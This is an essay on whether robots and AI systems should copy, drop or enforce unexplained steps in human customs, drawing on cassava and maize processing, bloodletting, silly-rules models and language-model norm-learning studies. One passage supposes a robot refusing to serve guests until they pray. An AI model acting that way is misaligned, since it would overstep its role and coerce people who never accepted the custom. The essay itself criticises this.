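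In *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, Chen and Wu (2024) used that study to estimate the effect across the DRC. They assumed a loss of 0.19 IQ points for each milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour. At the median of 12.5 milligrams, the estimated loss is about 2.4 points, although the uncertainty range starts at zero. No parent could detect a loss that small in one child. If it is real, it fits Henrich's first and third premises better than konzo does, because konzo appears suddenly and often follows weeks of meals that people know can make them sick.

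### A cheaper step that does the same job

Once researchers understood how cassava loses its cyanide, they could design a new step. In the wetting method, a cook mixes the finished flour with water, spreads it in a layer no more than a centimetre thick, and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The remaining linamarin breaks down and the cyanide escapes into the air. The cook then makes porridge from the damp flour as usual. Wetting takes a few hours on the day of the meal, whereas proper soaking takes one or two more nights.

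Banea and colleagues taught the method in six DRC villages, where 68 to 94 per cent of families were using it regularly by the end. Average cyanide levels in the flour fell from 19–41 milligrams per kilogram to 8–12. The villages had 29 new cases of konzo in 2013 and none during the nine-month programme, which cost about $16 per person. The study had no comparison group, and the team visited every month, but such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

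The method did not catch on as well in Mozambique. Nhassico and colleagues found that 30 to 40 per cent of households used it in two villages, and fewer in a third. They attribute this to a lack of incentive, because there had been no drought for years and hardly any new cases. The method also removes the porridge's bitter taste, but that was evidently not incentive enough. These villages come close to what Henrich warns about, because people had heard what the step was for, saw no harm around them and mostly left it out. If the step had been an old, unquestioned custom, more of them might have been ready for the next drought.

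Henrich thinks that understanding a custom can destroy its value. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to decide where to look for caribou by heating a shoulder blade and reading the cracks as a map. He suggests that the cracks were more or less random, which kept the hunters from going back to places that caribou had learned to avoid. Hunters who stopped believing in the bones would probably have followed their hunches. But a robot that knew the purpose of the ritual could pick a direction at random without it.

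### Maize without the lime

Untreated maize can also cause disease. People who eat almost nothing else can develop pellagra, a deficiency of niacin (vitamin B3) that causes dark, peeling skin, diarrhoea and dementia, and can be fatal. Maize contains niacin, but most of it is chemically bound to other substances in the grain, and human digestion releases little of the bound form. The body can also make niacin from the amino acid tryptophan, but maize has little of that. Cooking maize in an alkali frees the bound niacin. Many of the peoples of the Americas who first lived on maize cooked it with lime, which is made by burning limestone, or with another alkali such as wood ash.

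Explorers and traders took maize across the Atlantic without the lime. Frank (2022), in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, points out that most of the sailors, merchants and slave traders who brought it to Africa did not cook. Frank explains the chemistry differently, saying that lime makes the tryptophan in maize usable, but the practical lesson is the same. In the late 1970s he treated pellagra at a hospital in Tanzania, where vitamin injections costing a few pennies cured patients within days. Many came back a year later, at the end of the dry season, when their families again had only stored maize to eat.

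European bakers made maize bread by their usual method for wheat bread, according to *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* (Revilla, Alves and colleagues, 2022). Maize dough made without alkali is brittle and sandy and does not hold together well. Treating maize with alkali therefore had a visible benefit, improving the dough, as well as a hidden one, freeing the niacin. Cooks found another way to improve the dough. In Portugal, for example, they mixed in wheat or rye flour to give it gluten. The bread held together, and nothing about it showed that the niacin was still bound. Pellagra later became common among poor people in northern Spain and Italy who lived mainly on maize.

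Most of these cooks had probably never seen anyone prepare maize with lime, so this was not false pruning. Even a learner that copied every action it saw would have made the same mistake. A robot could also miss the lime step if it learned to make tortillas from videos that start with ready-made dough.

In the southern United States, a change in milling may have removed a benefit that nobody had planned. Pellagra broke out there in 1906, although poor families had eaten much the same diet of cornmeal, molasses and fatty pork for generations. Frank blames a milling machine patented at the start of the century. It removed the oily germ of the grain, which made the meal keep longer but also took out much of its vitamin B3. The evidence is circumstantial, but people in cotton-mill towns that depended on company stores had far more pellagra than nearby country people who still used grindstones.

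The physician Joseph Goldberger showed that diet caused pellagra. In 1914 and 1915 he improved the food at two orphanages and in part of an asylum, and no new cases appeared the following spring. When his money ran out the next year, pellagra returned and affected 40 per cent of the children at one orphanage. This was in effect an omission test, and the result was clear because the harm appeared within a year and Goldberger knew what to look for.

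### How far each case supports copying

The Bandundu case gives good support for keeping an established step when the cook, crop and diet are unchanged, but much less for trusting that step in a drought. It also shows that copying can fail when people know a step matters but can't manage it. The Tukanoan wait supports keeping a step even after someone has given a reason for it, because that reason may not be the most important one. It is weaker evidence that people preserve useful steps through blind faith, since the cooks were also waiting for the sake of their bread.

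The history of maize supports copying more than the task seems to need, especially when a food or method moves to a new place. People who began growing maize outside the Americas needed to know how American cooks treated the grain before making dough, and a demonstration of the baking alone would not have helped them.

Cassava and maize processing are famous because scientists eventually found their hidden benefits, so they can't be used to estimate how often unexplained steps have such benefits. A custom's survival counts as evidence of its usefulness only under certain conditions. But finding the explanation can take centuries. Chemists identified the vitamin that prevents pellagra in 1937, more than four centuries after maize reached Europe. Until then, families who lived on maize could have protected themselves by copying the full American method of preparing it, without knowing why it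 worked.

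## How useless and harmful steps survive in traditions

Henrich's explanation for cassava processing, that people copied their more successful neighbours, is an example of selection among practices. Such selection can work whenever people do a job in different ways and some ways give visibly better results. After enough rounds of copying, the better ways become common, even if nobody knows which part makes them better. But learners who don't know which part matters will copy the rest too.

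Suppose 10 cooks in a village of 100 rest their dough. Their bread is better, so learners copy each of them twice as often as any other cook. The odds that a cook rests her dough then double with each round of copying, and after seven rounds 93 per cent of cooks do it. If the original ten also tap their rolling pins, because they all learned from a grandmother who did, and learners copy both steps, then 93 per cent of cooks end up tapping too, even though it does nothing for the bread.

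Selection can remove the tap only once some cooks rest their dough without tapping, and even then it works slowly. If these cooks are copied 1 per cent more often because they save a few seconds, their share takes about 460 rounds of copying to grow from 1 per cent to a half. At 25 years a round, that is roughly as long as people have been farming. A useful step with an equally small benefit would take just as long to spread.

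Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that people were able to spread across the world because they accumulated knowledge by copying each other, since no individual is clever enough to work out everything needed to live in a new habitat. In 1846 a well-equipped British expedition got stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and the whole crew died where the Netsilik people had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived after learning from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. This is good evidence for copying a successful way of life as a whole, but it doesn't show how many of the Netsilik's steps Amundsen could have left out.

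Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, objects that fixed recipes are only part of what such communities pass on. Pieces of stone differ too much for anyone to make a handaxe by repeating a set sequence, and an expert tracker can read combinations of tracks she has never seen. Selection among copied steps therefore explains procedures like soaking cassava better than it explains skills like toolmaking or tracking.

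### A wheel that improved without better understanding

*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) studied this process with a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes carries a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions. The wheel goes faster when the weights are close to the axle and when its centre of mass starts in a position that helps it accelerate at the start of the run.

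Derex and several of the same colleagues first used the wheel in 2019, with 14 chains of five students in France. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student saw the last two settings and their speeds. Students earned more if they and their successor did well. Between the first and fifth students, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, which closed about 70 per cent of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. The students also predicted which wheel was faster in ten pairs. Their average score was 4.60 at the start of the chains and 4.47 at the end.

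In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This had no clear effect on how quickly the wheels improved, and only 6 of the 56 inherited theories mentioned both factors that matter. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

Some researchers give reasoning a larger role. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes their view that people improve technology by working out how it functions. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second study with the same set-up, in which understanding did help improve performance. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, by contrast, holds that selectively copying successful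 solutions is enough.

Reasoning may have played some role in the 2019 results. Even students without a theory tended to put the centre of mass at the upper right, where it helps the wheel to start. Their intuitions probably supplied good candidates, and copying then preserved the best of them. The task was also unusually favourable to selection because the students learned the exact speed after every run, whereas a cook gets no comparable feedback on a gas check.

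In 2025, Derex and colleagues tested how well a useless idea survives under the same favourable conditions. They told 40 people, wrongly, that the wheel is faster when its vertical weights are further out than its horizontal ones. After five attempts with accurate feedback, 30 per cent of them still gave this theory, compared with none of the 40 people who had received no theory. The group given the false theory tried about as many different settings as the other group, but mostly ones that fitted it. Their final wheels were not reliably slower, so the theory did them little harm and the feedback gave them little reason to drop it.

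*Behavior and illusions* describes a similar result. Useless behaviour persisted in people who picked it up from others, but it faded or never lasted in people who learned alone, although the sessions were short. Engineers can inherit bad ideas too. Derex and colleagues mention early aircraft turbines whose designers fixed the blades too close to the hot part, which overheated the disc that held them. Engineers coped by using a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel, and took almost a decade to find the solution of moving the fixing point further away.

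### What Hadza bow makers know

Results from students using an unfamiliar wheel may not apply to experts who depend on their tools. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise, for example whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow.

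Hadza bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Boys as young as three start making bows by copying their elders, so a man can become an expert maker without being able to explain every feature.

Harris concludes that complete understanding isn't necessary, but that some important features of the bow do seem to be associated with causal knowledge. The interviews don't show whether the customary features help. To find out, someone would have to make bows with and without them and compare how they shoot. A robot that learned bow making from these men would have good reason to ask them about each feature, but it could not treat the answer "that is how we make them" as evidence that the feature works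 or that it is useless.

### Practices that did nothing or did harm

For more than two thousand years, European doctors treated many illnesses by draining blood. Aird's *River of life letting blood* describes how George Washington's doctors took three to four litres from him on the day he died in 1799. An adult has about five litres. Washington was already gravely ill, so his death alone is weak evidence that bloodletting was harmful, but studies in the early nineteenth century began to show that it was. Doctors now use it for only a few conditions.

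In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) found that the prestige of ancient physicians can't fully explain why bloodletting was so common. In a large database of ethnographic reports, many unrelated cultures let blood, for different complaints and in different ways. The researchers then had Americans pass stories along chains of people. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. The idea that a sick body contains something that needs to come out seems to appeal to people whether or not they have a tradition of bloodletting.

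How common a practice is depends partly on how appealing it is, which can also work against useful practices. In the abstract of her lecture, *Talk by Helena Miton*, Miton pairs bloodletting with vaccination, which works but meets hostility because of how people think about it.

Discarding the first breast milk is almost the reverse of processing cassava, because its harm is hidden. In parts of South Asia and Africa, many mothers have thrown away colostrum, the thick yellowish milk of the first few days, often because people considered it dirty or bad for the baby. Colostrum is rich in antibodies, and the World Health Organization recommends that babies start breastfeeding within an hour of birth. Where infections kill many infants anyway, no family could easily notice the harm the custom was doing.

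Cargo cults are the best-known case of people copying the visible part of a process without the part that mattered. During the Second World War, aircraft brought large amounts of goods to military bases in Melanesia. After the troops left, members of some religious movements built imitation airstrips or drilled with bamboo rifles, hoping more goods would come. They had seen the landings and the drills, but not the factories that made the goods. Many anthropologists dislike the term "cargo cult", partly because these movements also had political and religious aims. Those aims gave members reasons to continue when no goods arrived, so the practices may not have been useless to them.

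### How a useless cure can spread faster than a good one

A bad treatment can have an advantage over a good one because its users stay ill and go on using it. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, built a model of this. Someone who is ill tries a treatment, and others who are ill see it and start using it too. In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use the treatment only while they are ill. The average number of new users that one user recruits is

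*w* = α / (μ + ν + θ + σ + τ)

Here α is the number of people a patient would recruit in a year of illness. The denominator is the sum of the rates at which patients stop recruiting because they die (μ and ν), give up on the treatment (θ) or recover. Recovery happens at a natural rate σ, which the treatment changes by τ. A useless treatment has τ = 0, and a harmful one has a negative τ. If *w* is below 1, the treatment tends to die out.

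People notice when a treatment isn't working, so in the model they give up sooner when recovery is slower, at rate θ = ρ exp(−*a*(σ + τ)). The constants ρ and *a* set how impatient they are. In Tanaka and colleagues' standard example, an untreated illness lasts two months, patients recruit 12 people a year, and users of a useless treatment give up after six months on average. The table shows the values of *w* calculated from their formulas.

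| Effect on the length of the illness | One illness, only patients recruit | One illness, recovered people recruit too | Illness returns, only patients recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| None | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Halves it | 0.99 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

When people fall ill only once, the useless treatment spreads and the good one slowly disappears, because its users recover before recruiting anyone to replace them. The good treatment easily outcompetes the useless one if recovered people keep recommending it, even a tenth as often as they did while ill, or if the illness returns about six months after each recovery. Treatments that also prevent relapses spread less readily, since their users have fewer occasions to demonstrate them. Anything that makes people reluctant to abandon a treatment, such as loyalty to traditional remedies, helps bad treatments spread.

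The result depends on the assumption that people copy a treatment without judging whether it worked for the person they copied. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an observer can seldom tell whether the other person had the same illness or would have recovered anyway. They expect fewer useless practices in the search for food, because hunger returns every day and people can see what a method yields. Cooking steps meant to improve the bread should therefore be more trustworthy than folk cures, while cooking steps meant to protect the family's health are closer to the cures.

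### When a false belief pays

Some useless behaviour persists because ignoring a real danger is much worse than reacting to a false one. In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko modelled this for natural selection. Suppose an animal hears the grass rustle. Let *p* be the probability that a predator caused it, *b* the benefit of fleeing when there is a predator, and *c* the cost of fleeing. Selection favours fleeing if

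*p* × *b* > *c*

If one rustle in 50 is a predator and *b* is 200 times *c*, the left side is four times the right side. The animal should flee every time, although it will be wrong 49 times out of 50.

Selection can even favour reacting to something that is never dangerous. Suppose leaves also rustle overhead, just as often, and never because of a predator. An animal that can't tell the two sounds apart faces an average *p* of 1 in 100. Fleeing still does twice as much good as harm on average, so the animal should run from leaves as well. An animal that could tell the sounds apart would do better by ignoring the leaves.

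The inequality can explain rituals and precautions that take little effort, such as a fisherman's refusal to sail on a certain day, if some of the habits that people group with them prevent disasters. It is a poor defence of bloodletting, because losing litres of blood makes *c* large. The inequality also depends on the actual values of *b* and *c*. Someone who performs a ritual to escape a curse may think that *b* is enormous, but escaping a curse that doesn't exist has no benefit.

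This makes a precaution's survival weaker evidence that it works. If the burden of a precaution is a thousandth of the harm it might prevent, keeping it can be worthwhile even when the chance that it works is only slightly above one in a thousand. A robot may have good reason to copy such a precaution, but it shouldn't conclude from the precaution's survival that the step probably works.

### When a long history is good evidence

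A step's survival is evidence that it is useful only if useless steps are less likely to survive than useful ones. Suppose a robot initially assigns an odd step a 10 per cent probability of being useful, and 90 per cent of useful steps last a century. If 60 per cent of useless steps also last that long, a century of use raises the probability to only 14 per cent. If only 5 per cent of useless steps do, it rises to 67 per cent.

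Frequent use is one thing that helps people notice useless or harmful steps. Families who make flatbread every day see hundreds of results a year, whereas a ritual for ending droughts may be tried once in a decade, and the drought will end with or without it.

The results also have to differ visibly between people who take the step and people who don't. If everyone takes it, there is nobody to compare with. A large community can sometimes notice an effect that a single family would miss. If a gas cylinder leaks one evening in a thousand, one household will have a leak about once every three years, but a village of a hundred households will have around 36 a year. Neighbours who compared notes could learn that checking the cylinder prevents accidents. Even a village may be too small to detect harm that takes decades to appear or has many other causes.

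Agreement between groups, like agreement between cooks, is stronger evidence that a step works if they arrived at it separately. But bloodletting shows that separate origins aren't enough, because people everywhere may find the same bad idea attractive. Agreement is more convincing when people are unlikely to think of the step without seeing it work.

The kayaks of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland are a possible example. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, and the group went without them for about 40 years. Migrants from Baffin Island then reintroduced kayaks, which were large and broad like the ones they made at home. Over the next half-century, the Polar Inuit's kayaks became small and sleek, like those of West Greenland. This change is good evidence that the sleek shape suits local conditions if the Polar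 Inuit reached it by trial and error, but much weaker evidence if they copied West Greenlanders. The 40 years without kayaks also suggest that a step's absence shouldn't be treated as evidence that people don't need it. The group had lost bows and fishing spears as well, and its population grew once it had these tools again.

Finally, present conditions have to resemble those in which people developed the step. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may succeed while conditions stay the same, but will struggle to adapt it when materials or surroundings change, as with cassava in a drought. A custom can also continue after its purpose is gone, as when a cook keeps picking stones out of flour that a modern mill has already cleaned.

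Resting the dough does well on these criteria because bakers do it often and in many places, and they can feel the difference when they roll the dough out. Double-tapping the rolling pin does poorly because only one cook does it. Gas cylinders have been common in kitchens for only a few generations, and most evenings pass without a leak, so the case for the gas check rests on what is known about gas rather than on tradition.

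### How often odd steps are useful

The examples sceptics often cite, such as bloodletting and cargo cults, are as unrepresentative as famous successes like cassava processing, so neither kind shows how often odd steps are useful. Even a robot that understood selection perfectly would need a starting probability that an odd step is useful. The 10 per cent in the example above was assumed only for the arithmetic.

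Tanaka and colleagues cite one figure that helps a little in making an estimate. Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3 per cent of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines, either as unsafe or as ineffective. But the figure covers only products that someone hoped to register, which are not a random sample of traditions. It also combines two reasons for rejection, and an unsafe medicine may still work. Because it applies to whole remedies, it doesn't measure how many steps in preparing an approved remedy are necessary.

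A better estimate would start from a random sample of practices in an ethnographic database like the one Miton and colleagues used. Researchers would list every step that looked useless to an outsider before investigating any of them, then test each one, including for effects that take years to appear. They would need separate rates for food, medicine and tools, because people can see when a fishing method catches little and drop it, but often can't see whether a medical treatment works.

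## Steps that matter because other people expect them

People can learn something from a step that has no physical effect, so a study that tested odd steps only for their effects on food, tools and health would wrongly class saying grace as useless. Such a step can show that someone belongs to the group, which *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) describes as a function of social norms in general. It can also reassure people, as when a vegetarian guest sees the cook take out a separate knife. Less obviously, such steps may show whether people still enforce the group's rules.

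### Important rules and silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They shot most of their game with a shotgun.

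A learner that assumed the arrows were only for hunting would probably stop smoking the feathers, and might stop making most of the arrows. But these practices seem to be rules as well as habits. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him for it. He is also the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so they may be mocking his arrows partly because they already see him as an outsider.

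Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, as with a dress code. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to the people who follow them, and those people may take offense at anyone who breaks one and punish them. Saying grace is a silly rule in this sense if the family insists on it. Tapping the rolling pin isn't a rule, because nobody would object if the cook stopped.

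### What members learn from silly rules

Important rules protect people only if somebody enforces them, so a member deciding whether to stay in a group needs to know how many others would act against a violation. She may rarely see the important rules tested, but silly rules give her more chances to find out.

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, each interaction involves an outsider who could break a rule and two group members, one a potential victim and the other a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always act against violations and signal this in every interaction, which slightly lowers their payoff. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is zero either way, but both members still see whether the other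 is a punisher. Before each interaction, members can leave the group for a payoff of zero.

If signalling is free, staying in the group is worthwhile when more than half its members are punishers. Suppose 60 per cent are, and a member has had 11 interactions, all under important rules. There is about a 25 per cent chance that fewer than half the people she met were punishers, which could persuade her to leave a group worth staying in. If the group also has nine silly interactions for every important one, she meets 110 people in the same time, and the chance falls to about 1 per cent. This works because silly interactions in the model don't make important ones rarer.

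Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings, in three situations:

- In stable groups, 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this. Silly rules had little left to teach, and groups with more of them were more likely to shrink or collapse.

- In groups whose confidence had been shaken, 60 per cent were still punishers, but members were very unsure of it. Meeting a single non-punisher would lower a member's estimate from 60 to 40 per cent. When signalling was cheap and nine in ten interactions were silly, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were less common, the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised.

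- In groups where enforcement really had declined, only 40 per cent were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed fastest, which in this case was the better outcome.

These benefits depend on silly rules taking little from members' payoffs. With 60 per cent punishers, a member gains an average of 0.1 from each important interaction, counting the half in which she is the bystander. Suppose each signal reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02. If there are no silly rules, she comes out ahead. If nine in ten interactions are silly, she signals ten times for every important interaction and loses 0.2, twice what she gains. In the stable simulations with the same loss per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members.

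The model explains a rule about feather colour better than it explains four hours a day of arrow-making, because the Awá could surely learn who enforces their rules with less work.

### What the model implies for a robot

A model can explain why silly rules exist without implying that a robot must follow them. Members of these groups learn from how bystanders respond, and the outsider's obedience matters only because it depends on the bystander. If a robot said grace every evening regardless of who was there, nobody could learn from it whether the family still cared.

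Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether adding many machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would deprive people of information about enforcement. They also leave open whether silly rules would lose some of their value as signals if machines enforced them.

They make a stronger case that a machine should be able to tell silly rules from important ones. Otherwise it may expect dress codes to vary as little between places as rules against speeding. When it can't follow every rule, it may also cut back on all of them equally instead of prioritizing the important ones. But sorting rules this way requires knowing what they do. A visitor who knew nothing about vitamins could easily have classed adding ash to maize as a silly rule. A robot in a hurry that dropped every rule it classed as silly would also drop some with hidden functions.

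### A harmless taboo among poisonous berries

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies whether a silly rule can help a group learn to follow an important one. In a computer game, eight artificial agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry that agent eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to work out which berry was responsible.

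Agents can also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fires loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. One version of the game has no rules about berries. In the second, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one appears in a different colour to the others, and whoever hits it with the beam receives 35 points, a net gain of 15. In the third, the same happens to agents that eat either the poisonous berry or one particular harmless berry.

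The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. They first became better at punishing and then began to avoid the forbidden berry. Adding the harmless taboo led to more violations and more punishment early on, but agents with two taboos later ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one and spent less time poisoned. Some groups with one taboo also went back to punishing agents that had broken no rule, while groups with two stayed accurate once they had learned whom to punish.

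The harmless taboo raised the groups' total scores only temporarily. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the increase was clear only in the third and fourth. Every justified punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and the harmless taboo also forbids a berry that is safe to eat.

In a later manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) attribute the effect to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice enforcing one taboo helps agents enforce the other. Agents must learn to avoid each berry separately, but they learn this more easily when punishment is quick and reliable. Among 15 groups with one taboo, those that did more punishing early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later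 (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker among the 15 groups with two taboos, at −0.50, and could be due to chance.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the researchers supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show how such rules arise. They also didn't compare the harmless taboo with a second useful one, which might have provided the same practice and prevented some harm. According to the paper, the result is possible only because the agents have to learn how to enforce rules. Most adults already know how to object when someone starts eating before grace. The practice came from violations, so a robot that never broke the harmless taboo would not have provided any.

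### Language models as newcomers

Before a robot can decide how to handle a custom, it has to notice that people enforce it. Children readily treat a demonstrated step as a rule and may protest when someone leaves it out. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can work out a group's rules from interaction alone.

A small language model, the newcomer, answered difficult exam questions alongside two other models that followed a secret rule, one of 48 chosen to be arbitrary. For example, one rule required a ± symbol in every reply, and another required the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the others withheld their reasoning without explaining why. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first and then took part increasingly often.

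With only a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly and rarely followed the rule. Using a stronger model such as Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's drafts to fit the group, and tried four ways of doing this with different editing models. The table gives average rates of following the rule.

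| What the rule required | Rate |
|---|---|
| Adding a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Controlling the whole reply, such as its length | 32% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

Results depended heavily on the editing model. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. The best editing method, which scored 61 per cent, rewrote the draft to resemble the other models' messages without stating a rule. But this method was unreliable. With it, Qwen3 8B began its replies with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required that word, but with "zorbax" only 2 per cent of the time under an otherwise identical rule.

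Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best generally copied the most habits. In one case the rule was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The model identified this rule but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every reply. An omission test would have been easy, because the newcomer could have left out the star and seen whether the others still replied.

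The models didn't become more selective about copying habits when the habits left less room for the answer. Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and gave the other models habits such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half. Children are more selective, at least when copying would destroy something valuable. Most of the models tested were small, so the strongest current ones may do better.

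*NormGym* (2026), another test of how language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms, found that the agents learned from their own violations but not from seeing others obey or break the rules. An agent like this could watch the family scold a child for eating before grace and still not learn the rule until it was scolded too. Training agents to predict what they and others are allowed to do helped somewhat.

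### Predicting, respecting and performing a custom

Once a robot has identified a custom, it still has to decide how to respond. It can predict that the family will say grace and time the bread accordingly, and it can respect the custom by waiting quietly until they finish. It can do both without performing the custom, which would mean saying the words itself.

One way to decide whether a robot can take over a step from a cook is to ask whether she would be satisfied if a neighbour did it for her. If the neighbour closes the gas valve, she doesn't need to, but if the neighbour says grace in another room, the cook still hasn't said it. A robot can't say it for her either, just as it couldn't apologise on her behalf without her knowing.

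The vegetarian guest cares what happens to the food, so whoever prepares it has to use a separate knife, including the robot if it cuts the vegetables. The guest may also want to see the robot use a second knife, but this should reassure them only if the robot has kept that knife away from the meat.

The Awá arrows are harder to classify. A machine could easily use dark feathers and smoke them, but each man makes his arrows to suit his own height and is buried with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine that ignored the rules would violate the Awá's moral code. That is a good reason not to give an Awá man brightly coloured arrows, but it doesn't settle whether he would want a machine to make his arrows at all.

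In a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI systems should recognise rules, comply with them and also help enforce them. The case for enforcement is fairly strong for rules against harming people but much weaker for saying grace. A robot that refused to serve guests until they had prayed would be using the family's custom to control people who had never accepted it.

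Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, decide when to make exceptions to rules by treating rules as shortcuts to what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours who would hear a New Year's Eve party have been invited and are happy for it to continue, an AI system that knew this would have good reason to support an exception. Similarly, if the bread starts to burn during grace, the family would probably want the robot to quietly take it off the heat, even if they normally expect it to keep still.

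Models told to imagine such a negotiation did almost perfectly on a test of 240 cases that an AI agent might face. Those told to rely on rules did well on ordinary cases but poorly on cases where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. However, Levine and colleagues used the same theory of agreement to choose the correct answers, so the test shows that models can apply the theory but not that it is right. Imagining an agreement is also risky when a robot knows little about the people involved, because it might wrongly decide, for example, that the vegetarian guest wouldn't mind a shared knife.

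### Customs that people would rather drop

Even a custom that everyone follows may be unjust or unpopular. Coggins and Steinert point out that most white Americans supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, so a robot that learned its customs from the majority would have learned to segregate. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale in a household. If the women in a family always eat last, a robot trained on recordings of their meals would serve the men first, and nothing in the recordings would show that this was wrong.

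People also follow customs they privately dislike because they think everyone else approves. Coggins and Steinert cite a study of students who joined in binge drinking partly because they didn't realise how many others were also uncomfortable with it. If a robot learns such a custom by watching, its behaviour makes the custom look more popular, which gives people who might have objected another reason to keep quiet.

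A robot could preserve a custom by making it easier to keep. People may drop an elaborate way of laying the table because they are tired of doing it. If a robot takes over the work, they lose that reason to stop, and the custom may continue after no one wants it. Leaving out every such step isn't neutral either, because the robot would be changing the family's customs without asking.

Customs also change, and when someone stops following a custom, the robot can't immediately tell whether that person is being rude or is the first of many to give it up. Coggins and Steinert give the example of handshakes, which many Europeans abandoned within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot that updated too slowly would have kept offering its hand, while one that updated too readily could drop a custom because of a single rude guest.

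Coggins and Steinert suggest involving users in the design and asking them whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect them to. In a family, the robot might have to ask each person separately, since the women who eat last may not feel free to complain in front of the men. Private answers could show that nobody wants the custom, but the robot would need permission to share them.

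## Comparing the cost of dropping, keeping and testing a step

A robot often has to decide about a step before anyone knows whether it matters. Even then, the designer can compare what the possible mistakes would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the step matters, *L* the average loss from leaving it out once if it does, and *c* the cost of doing it once. The robot should keep the step if

*p* × *L* > *c*

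For a step that costs 1 and guards against a loss of 1,000, this holds at any *p* above 0.1 per cent. The unit can be money or minutes of someone's time, as long as *L* and *c* use the same one. *L* is an average, so it accounts for rare harm. If the gas cylinder leaks one evening in a thousand and a missed leak does 1,000,000 of damage, *L* for the gas check is 1,000.

Foster and Kokko used the same inequality for animals fleeing a rustle in the grass, but a designer has to estimate the values in it.

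### Imagined disasters and accumulated costs

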